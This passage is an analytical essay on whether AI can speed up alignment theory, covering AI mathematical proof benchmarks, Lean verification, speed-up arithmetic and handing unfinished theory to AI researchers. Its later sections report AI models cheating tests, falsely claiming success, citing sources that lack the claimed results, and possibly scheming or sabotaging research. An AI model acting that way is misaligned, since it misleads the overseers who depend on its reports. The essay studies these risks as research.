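The second round had stricter rules. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves, gave each one at most 24 hours and allowed no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system wrote each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

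One of the seven problems was whether a heat equation with random disturbances can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three specialists took four to five weeks to prove that it can't. One AI system proved it in less than a day, with a different argument that impressed the referees. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at all ten problems cost $117, compared with $4,799 for the most expensive system.

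The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published work. They made no substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work. The referees complained that AI proofs detailed routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. One system tried to prove that a certain structure cannot exist, although it does.

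In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AIs on 68 problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his public list of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five AIs in the first test, solved two of the 68 (3 per cent). By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 in total, according to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). That count includes attempts with larger budgets and other models, so it doesn't show how well Astra would do on a second try.

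Many of the new solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. They were written by an unreleased model, which OpenAI had set to work on about 4,000 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported 372 solved problems and average computing use equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.

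One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that the function's important zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscript claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

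By these figures, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough. It has not said which problems the model failed to solve.

On 26 October the company announced three more results. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating a needle in as little space as possible. The company withheld another, a 1,147-page proof about the equations behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

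### How much anyone has checked

Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By late November the share of main results with such code had risen to about 42 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean code will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advised people not to believe that a single agent solved these problems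 from a single prompt until others can run the model.

There is also a dispute about how much the model did alone. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

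AI solved 127 long-standing problems in a matter of weeks, even counting only the results with Lean code. It can therefore greatly speed up the search for proofs, at least on some problems.

### The steps that the tests leave out

A theorist has to choose a question, turn it into exact definitions and a statement that can be proved or refuted, find a proof, check it, and judge whether the theorem is relevant to real systems. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents, the variables they use to study which concepts different minds share, provides an example of each step.

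| Step | Example from natural latents | Evidence about AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Asking when one agent's concepts translate into another's | Very little |
| Formalization | Defining mediation and redundancy | AI can translate existing statements into Lean, with people reviewing the result |
| Proof | Showing that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's | Hundreds of results |
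| Checking | Confirming that each step follows | Lean code for about 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results |
| Judging relevance | Looking for natural latents in an image-generating network | None from these tests |

First Proof tests only whether AI can prove statements that mathematicians have already written down. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can find them.

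Proof was a small part of the work behind their seventh problem. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed it, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the object, and that its properties were fairly easy to deduce once one understood the definition. He and his collaborators proved one property in about an hour. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger one before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately. An AI that answered both questions immediately would have saved them about three or four hours.

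Noticing how a problem connects to other mathematics can also matter more than the proof. The third problem asks for which values of *p* an inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The mathematicians who set it settled the question for extremely small *p* by noticing a link to a famous unsolved conjecture. One AI system reduced the problem to essentially a case of that conjecture but didn't recognize it, so it missed a published theorem that would have let it make more progress. It did prove the inequality for a family of values of *p*, a result that appears to be new.

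People also prepared the Erdős problems. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine. Fifty of the 68 Lean statements came from an existing library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI helped write the rest, and Bloom checked that each matched the original question.

Alignment theorists often don't have a question ready to hand over in this way. At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell knew they needed another foothold but not what it would look like. An AI that could prove anything they wrote down would have helped only once they knew what to write. Faster proofs would not have fixed Wentworth's earlier delays either, because in 2022 his algorithms were behind schedule while his theory was ahead.

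An AI could prove that some class of strategies solves Kosoy's grain of truth problem, but somebody would still have to decide whether the class was natural or just a trick that satisfied the definition.

On the other hand, AI that finds proofs quickly can help with the earlier steps. A theorist with ten candidate definitions could rule out most of them overnight by asking AI to look for counterexamples. Formalizing a proof can also expose mistakes in the concepts. *VALG* (2026), a paper on AI agents for machine-learning theory, describes a project in which people designed the proof strategies and AI helped write the Lean code. The work revealed hidden assumptions and missing steps in the standard presentations. If alignment theorists spend years on definitions that a quick counterexample would have ruled out, proof-finding AI could save them much of that time.

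AI may also be starting to choose questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or that ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification, but someone probably will before long.

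Even if AI becomes good at making conjectures, it may not choose the ones that alignment needs. Mathematicians can value a conjecture because it is beautiful or connects two fields, whereas alignment theorists need theorems that apply to the machines people build. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication shows how large the gap between mathematical interest and practical use can be. Multiplying two large grids of numbers is the main calculation in neural networks. The new method lowers the exponent for how fast the number of operations grows with grid size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, that alone would cut the number of operations to about a third (10,000 to the power of 0.12 is 3.0). But the exponent leaves out a fixed multiplier, which can be enormous, and nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

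### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians disagree about what they have gained. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. In September, 28 Fields medalists had warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 of their colleagues signed the letter.

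Many of OpenAI's papers run to over 100 pages. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he read and thought they cited other people's work better.

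Proofs that people can't understand are a practical problem for alignment theory. When each step builds on the one before, the person who takes the next step has to know why the last one worked. If theorists cannot follow an AI's proof, they may have a true theorem and still not know what to ask next. The AI could take the next step itself, but people would then depend on its judgement about where the theory should go, which raises the question of whether they can trust it.

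This worry is weaker where a theorem can be used without its proof. An engineer who needs a guarantee about learning speed can look up the theorem and check that its conditions hold. But Wentworth and Kosoy are still trying to find the right concepts, and the idea behind a proof may help them more than the result does.

### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and the permitted axioms. This works for proofs of any length, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Epoch AI's benchmark also compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, so that a model can't score by proving an easier statement.

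Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system in which AI translates mathematics into Lean, Lean certifies the formal proof, and a judge has to compare that proof with the original statement and argument. No general procedure can make that comparison reliably in every case.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows how a written proof and its formalization can differ. The model found the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compares the Lean code with the written paper. It reports that the code often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the paper does, so the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution,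 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

The mismatch matters less for Navier–Stokes than it would in alignment, because mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the problem long before anyone solved it. Anyone who doubts the result can compare a short piece of code with that statement, whereas alignment theorists have no agreed statement to use for such a check.

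Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never takes a forbidden action, but mistakenly writes a Lean definition of "forbidden" that no action can meet. Lean will then accept a proof that any given agent is safe. A careful reader would probably catch that mistake, but might read the definitions many times without noticing a subtler one, such as a model of the user that leaves out wishes the user has never expressed.

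Software can reduce how much people have to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that picks out the parts of a project whose meaning could affect its main theorems. In a project on the prime number theorem, which consists mostly of proofs, the tool cut the material for human review by 99 per cent. In one on a digital signature scheme, which consists mostly of definitions, the reduction was only 27 per cent. Much of the difficulty in alignment theory lies in its definitions, so it may be closer to the signature project.

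In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves this theorem in Lean, presents it as a foundation for alignment, and then defines alignment as a formal relation between an agent's preferences and human values. The machine-checked proof removes doubts about the logic, but the definition takes human values as given. Most of the problem is working out what those values are and how to make an AI act on them.

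### AI-assisted results in alignment theory

A brief search found no theorem in alignment theory that AI had proved or helped to prove, including on the research problems of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. The search does not rule such results out, since it did not cover the forums where theorists post much of their work on natural latents and learning-theoretic guarantees.

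AI has made progress in neighbouring fields. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) lists several recent results in information theory that researchers obtained with AI's help. Natural latents belong to the same kind of mathematics, because mediation and redundancy are conditions on how much information some variables carry about others. The Lean project that *VALG* describes covers standard results in learning theory, which Kosoy's work builds on. AI can probably already prove some useful lemmas for both programmes.

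Machine-checked proofs would take more preparation. Lean's mathematical library contains only some basic information theory, such as a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Current models tend to start each proof from scratch and write long proofs that other projects can't easily reuse. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* also points out that researchers have to state the definitions, assumptions and result to be proved precisely before AI can search effectively for a proof. In alignment theory, the research often consists of working these out.

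### How large a speed-up theorists need

Suppose a theory needs 25 years of serial work and has to be finished within five years. Theorists work at human speed for the first year, and then AI begins to help. That leaves 24 years of work to do in four years, so a sixfold speed-up is enough if it applies to every step.

If a tenth of the remaining work stays at human speed, that part takes 2.4 years. The other 21.6 years of work must then fit into the 1.6 years left, so AI has to make it 13.5 times as fast. If a fifth stays at human speed, that part takes 4.8 years, and the theorists miss the deadline even if AI does everything else instantly.

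If *f* is the share of the work that stays at human speed, the speed-up that the rest needs is

24(1 − *f*) / (4 − 24*f*).

It grows without limit as *f* approaches one sixth. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table's last column shows what happens if AI also brings the deadline closer, so that only two years remain after the first.

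| Share of work at human speed | Speed-up needed with four years left | Speed-up needed with two years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 12 times |
| 5% | 8.1 times | 28.5 times |
| 10% | 13.5 times | Impossible |
| 15% | 51 times | Impossible |
| 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

A small amount of human work is enough to use up these margins. If a chain contains 30 important results and theorists need a month to absorb each one, reading alone takes them two and a half years, about a tenth of the remaining work. If they need two months for each, reading takes five years and they miss the deadline.

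Proofs that AI can't find would add to the human share of the work. In June, four systems between them solved seven of First Proof's ten problems. If a chain consisted of similar problems of equal length, people would still have to do three tenths of it, well over the limit of one sixth. Newer models would presumably solve more. But theorists working on a serial chain can't skip even one lemma that the AI fails to prove, whereas OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and publish the solutions that its model found.

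At the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic, the remaining 24 years of theory work would take about 14 years. The comparison is rough, because AI companies have to wait for experiments that use scarce chips, and mathematicians mostly don't. The speed-up may also rise quickly. Still, the calculation shows that a large speed-up in some tasks can produce a much smaller one in research as a whole.

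The result also depends on when AI becomes useful. If that happens only at the end of year three, theorists have two years to do the remaining 22 years of work, so they need an elevenfold speed-up on every step.

Someone who expects a shorter path can be far more hopeful. Wentworth's private schedule in 2021 was eight years. On that schedule, theorists would have seven years of work left when AI begins to help, and would need to work only 1.75 times as fast to finish in time. If a fifth of the work stayed at human speed, the rest would need to go 2.2 times as fast. People who agree about what AI did in 2026 can therefore disagree about whether it will speed up alignment theory enough, because one of them thinks the path is three times as long.

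The last column of the table applies only to forecasts that don't account for AI speeding up AI research. If such a forecast puts the deadline five years away, applying the figure of 1.7 shrinks the four years after the first to about 2.4, and the theorists need a tenfold speed-up instead of a sixfold one. Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, already include this effect, so shortening their timelines again would count the same acceleration twice.

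## Handing unfinished theory to AI researchers

If AI takes over alignment research before the deadline, theorists could leave it an unfinished theory to complete. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that this gives people a good reason to work now on theories they have no hope of finishing themselves.

### Why unfinished theory could still be useful

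Nesov expects AI systems to eventually do alignment research, first alongside people and later alone. Somebody will then have to choose what they work on, and people can only choose among programmes that someone has already set out clearly enough to describe in a prompt. They can tell the AI to continue such a programme even if it is incomplete. Without one, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth studying. Theorists who make partial progress now therefore improve the later choice, even in research that would take people decades to make practical.

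He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Work on interpreting language models, or on AI control (ways of getting safe work out of an AI that may be misaligned), is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

Nesov's argument doesn't depend on long timelines. Manheim defended foundational research partly because AGI might come late, but someone certain that AI will automate research in 2027 can still accept Nesov's reasoning. The argument does require a period in which AI can do good theoretical work and nobody has yet built a dangerous system. One reader called this assumption reasonable but not guaranteed. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the period might last only about a year.

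Human theorists would not save the AI much time. If AI works twelve times as fast as people, three years of human theory saves it three months. At a hundred times the speed, it saves eleven days. Another reader compared alignment with research on ageing, where scientists follow the same people for decades and a later AI can't recover measurements that nobody took. Theory is different, because a fast AI could rederive a missing lemma in an afternoon. Nesov's case therefore depends on theorists being better than the AI at judging which questions matter.

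### Whether AI needs people to choose the direction

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this for a more practical kind of alignment research. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the AI researchers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

They chose ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Five AI researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the AI researchers read one another's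 results before trying again.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall, where an ordinary average would give 53 per cent. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

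For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

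Another part of the experiment is relevant to Nesov's argument. The AI researchers started with an idea from one of the human researchers in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so the AI did not need a person to pick the direction.

However, every run began with the same survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap that the AI closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The AI researchers also followed the literature closely. About 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an approach published in 2023.

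Existing human research therefore strongly influenced what the AI tried, as Nesov would expect. Agent foundations has a far smaller literature and no benchmark that an AI could use to detect a bad choice. Human direction could help much more there, although Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Who would run the AI researchers

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that somebody has to decide to pursue the programme. He expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, or to let AI agents they trusted decide. If they did not respect a line of research, their AI workforce would probably never pursue it, and the human work on it would be wasted. He concluded that theorists should focus on gaining credibility and building agreement about how their research would help. This would be hard because theorists still disagree about what the questions are.

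Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong people in mind. He argued that because no company was far ahead of the others or kept its best models private for long, outsiders could use public models to do the research themselves. He advised theorists to learn to use AI researchers productively instead of trying to persuade company leaders.

Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies own the computing power. He expected that once AI could automate research, they would use more of this power for their own projects and sell less, until nobody outside could compete. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and that it would be enough for one of them to keep selling access. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold up alignment research.

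The cost of proofs in 2026 supports him on this last point. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at the First Proof problems cost about $12 each, so a year's spending on one researcher in Kosoy's group would buy about 17,000 attempts. Developing a whole theory might take an AI far more computing power than answering a well-posed question, but nobody has measured how much more.

Teixeira's other point holds even if theory is easy to produce. Alignment researchers have to finish before somebody builds a dangerous system, so speeding up theory doesn't help if the companies speed up capabilities work even more.

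Thane Ruthenis thought that companies might stop offering their best models to the public. A model that is very good at hacking could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and one that can run a business by itself might earn the company more if used internally than if sold to customers. Companies might also sell only to large customers whose identity they had checked, perhaps at prices like the $20,000 a month that OpenAI was rumoured to be considering.

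Ruthenis added that a short delay matters more when progress is fast. If AI research accelerates enough, a model 90 days behind the leader could be as inferior to it as GPT-2 was to GPT-4. He hoped an organization friendly to alignment research would arrange early access for researchers it trusted.

By 2026 both Wentworth and Ruthenis were partly right. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who worked mostly at universities and public institutes, could run Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol for days on a budget of $3,000 per project. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI had also not released the model that wrote its October mathematics manuscripts.

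An independent theorist could therefore rent a strong AI researcher, though not the best one. This limit matters most if the handover happens in the last few months before the deadline, because a theorist who starts years earlier can wait for the better model to become public.

### What the work costs, and what it might spoil

One commenter accepted that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about a tenth as useful. Researchers who work on theory also have less time to test current systems or work on policy.

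The size of the discount can change the decision. Suppose a year of theory would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if there were time to finish it, while a year of practical work would reduce it by 0.2 points. A tenfold discount lowers the value of the theory to 0.1 points, which makes practical work the better choice, but a threefold discount lowers it only to 0.33 points, which makes theory better. The commenter did not explain where the factor of ten came from.

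The same commenter warned that a flawed programme could do harm by entrenching bad ideas. People might do better to give the AI less but better guidance, mainly about methods and how to verify results. The commenter also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in an argument that makes their work worthwhile. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it isn't evidence against it.

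In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI researchers usually settled on whatever method dominated the literature. On two of the failures, they abandoned their first approach once another scored better. An AI that inherits a mistaken definition of agency would have no score to reveal the mistake, and might produce thousands of correct theorems about the wrong thing. People could reduce this danger by assigning rival research programmes to different copies of the AI and leaving some copies without one.

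### Whether people could trust the results

People who share MIRI's outlook object that the plan is circular. An AI able to solve alignment would be powerful enough to be dangerous, so people would have to know it was aligned before they could rely on its answer. One reader of Nesov's essay wrote that the AI people want help from is misaligned, and that AI becomes harder to correct as it grows more powerful. Even if the AI were honest, people might be unable to tell a good solution from one that only seems plausible.

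In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) attributed a version of this second objection to Yudkowsky and thought it probably wrong. He wrote that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Christiano granted that this does not make the problem go away, because it isn't obvious why AI would solve alignment if people can't. He added that his main hopes did not depend on checking being easier than producing.

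If AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, the point he described is close. But there is still no good evidence that AI can work out the missing concepts in alignment theory.

Even if checking a theory is easier than producing one, it may still not be reliable enough. Suppose AI proposes 100 theories of alignment, only one of which is right, and reviewers have a 90 per cent chance of accepting the right one. The chance that an accepted theory is right then depends on how often reviewers accept wrong ones.

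| Chance of accepting a wrong theory | Chance that an accepted theory is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Reviewers can reject some good theories without losing much, because AI can quickly produce more, but accepting a bad one is dangerous if developers will use it to build a superintelligence.

In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that short timelines would force them to hand some of the work to AI, but that human understanding would probably remain the bottleneck, because somebody has to distinguish real progress from "slop". They therefore plan to keep studying the foundations until very late. Nesov would recommend the same work because it would give the AI a direction and teach theorists enough to judge its answers.

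### Starting with an AI no better than human experts

The charge of circularity is weaker if the AI doing the research is much less capable than the one people eventually need to align. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building such an AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence alone could also build this AI first and use its help. People may even be able to align only the weaker system on their own, and it could then help them align a superintelligence.

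Christiano and Yudkowsky had earlier disagreed in a similar way about Christiano's plan to build powerful aligned systems step by step from weaker ones. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had identified real difficulties. He had the impression that Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he did not clearly see why. If Yudkowsky is right, the first task, which Carlsmith considers easier, isn't much easier than solving alignment from scratch.

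Chen and colleagues ran a small test of a weaker model aligning a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and needed only about 2,400 examples. In an audit of the ten failures, the improved version scored 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The result is encouraging for a step-by-step plan, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only failures that people knew how to look for.

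Such plans also depend on developers stopping at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people, as a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out. Companies in a race have little reason to stop there, so the proposal would fit better with an enforced ceiling on capabilities, such as the one in Plan A.

### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

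An AI might also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even if AIs do neither, people could end up confident in a false result.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define a bus precisely. But people are systematically bad at judging other fuzzy tasks, such as working out what an experiment on today's AI implies about a more advanced one. Alignment research involves many of these harder-to-judge tasks.

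Training makes the problem worse because developers reward an AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For instance, an AI might save a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of its own goals, in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model it was meant to catch. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

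Results that rest on the same assumption can all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI is not scheming. Suppose reviewers start with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If they all rest on one doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, the chance is 33 per cent. Copies of one AI share the same training, so they may well share the assumption.

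Unlike the physicists who believed in the ether, alignment researchers might discover a shared mistake only after somebody has deployed a misaligned AI.

Current models also make false claims when they can't do a task. On impossible coding tasks, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 cases, most often when an AI resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Their tasks were possible, however, and they note that the AI was not trying hard to avoid detection. A theorist may ask an AI to prove a theorem without knowing whether it is true, so the task could be impossible. A proof checker would catch a false proof, but it wouldn't catch false claims about what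 a proven theorem means for real systems.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he would automate the experimental parts of alignment research first, then use that labour to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual parts. He thinks people can usually tell whether a number has improved, and have a good record of evaluating experimental science and mathematics. Their record is much weaker in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, where they can judge an answer only by thinking about it. One experiment would be to train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones whose answers researchers could check, which would help them predict how it would do on problems too hard for them to check.

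Evidence about an AI's motives could also partly make up for the difficulty of checking its work. Carlsmith compares this with a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. If researchers had good reason to think an AI was trying to help, they would need to look only for honest mistakes. A scheming AI could fake that evidence, so researchers would first have to detect or prevent scheming.

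A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on LessWrong suggested that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, and that hard work might not change this. Capabilities research ultimately has objective measures of success, such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. If capabilities research is easier to automate, automation would move the deadline up faster than it advanced the theory.

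### What happened when AI received an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research that had no score to maximize. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

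They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the AI gave up on those hypotheses after small, unconvincing tests. In the project on personas, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

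In the other project, the AI researcher rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts and found many of the faults that the human graders later named. The AI researcher responded mainly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It finished both projects with more than half of its budget for running the model unspent.

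GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about data tables. It did find better data, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. Newer models may already do better, and the AI had only six days, far less than the original researchers had. But time does not seem to have been the main problem, since the AI stopped exploring early.

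The AI's success on the ten measurable failures may not carry over to alignment theory. After half an hour of training, the AI could learn whether a method had worked, and it could keep the best of about 150 attempts. Someone had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and built a test for it. Alignment theorists are still deciding what to measure, and may not learn for years whether a definition was good. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

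Giving up early would be especially harmful in theoretical research. Wentworth failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life in 2022 and found natural latents the following year. An AI that treated the failure as proof that there was nothing to find would have stopped before finding them.

### What theorists could leave behind

People who hand over their theories can prepare for the weaknesses these experiments revealed. A reader of Nesov's essay thought the most valuable things to leave were a framework for verifying an approach and information about whether it could ultimately work. For natural latents, this could include a list of cases any theory of abstraction must get right, such as the temperature of a gas, and an explanation of why the image editor failed. Kosoy could state what would make a class of strategies natural, so that an AI could not satisfy her definition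 with a trick.

Theorists could also write down how much contrary evidence should lead researchers to abandon an idea, and supply examples of good work. Carlsmith lists the shortage of such examples, and of experts who can give feedback, among the reasons automation might fail. Both are scarce because alignment is such a young field.

Jurkovic suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy. By that reasoning, Wentworth and Lorell's months of work on the image editor are the kind of task to postpone, while choosing definitions is worth doing now. Theorists could also test the handover in advance. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an AI the notes, code and drafts from a completed project the AI has not seen, then comparing its continuation with what the human researchers did next.
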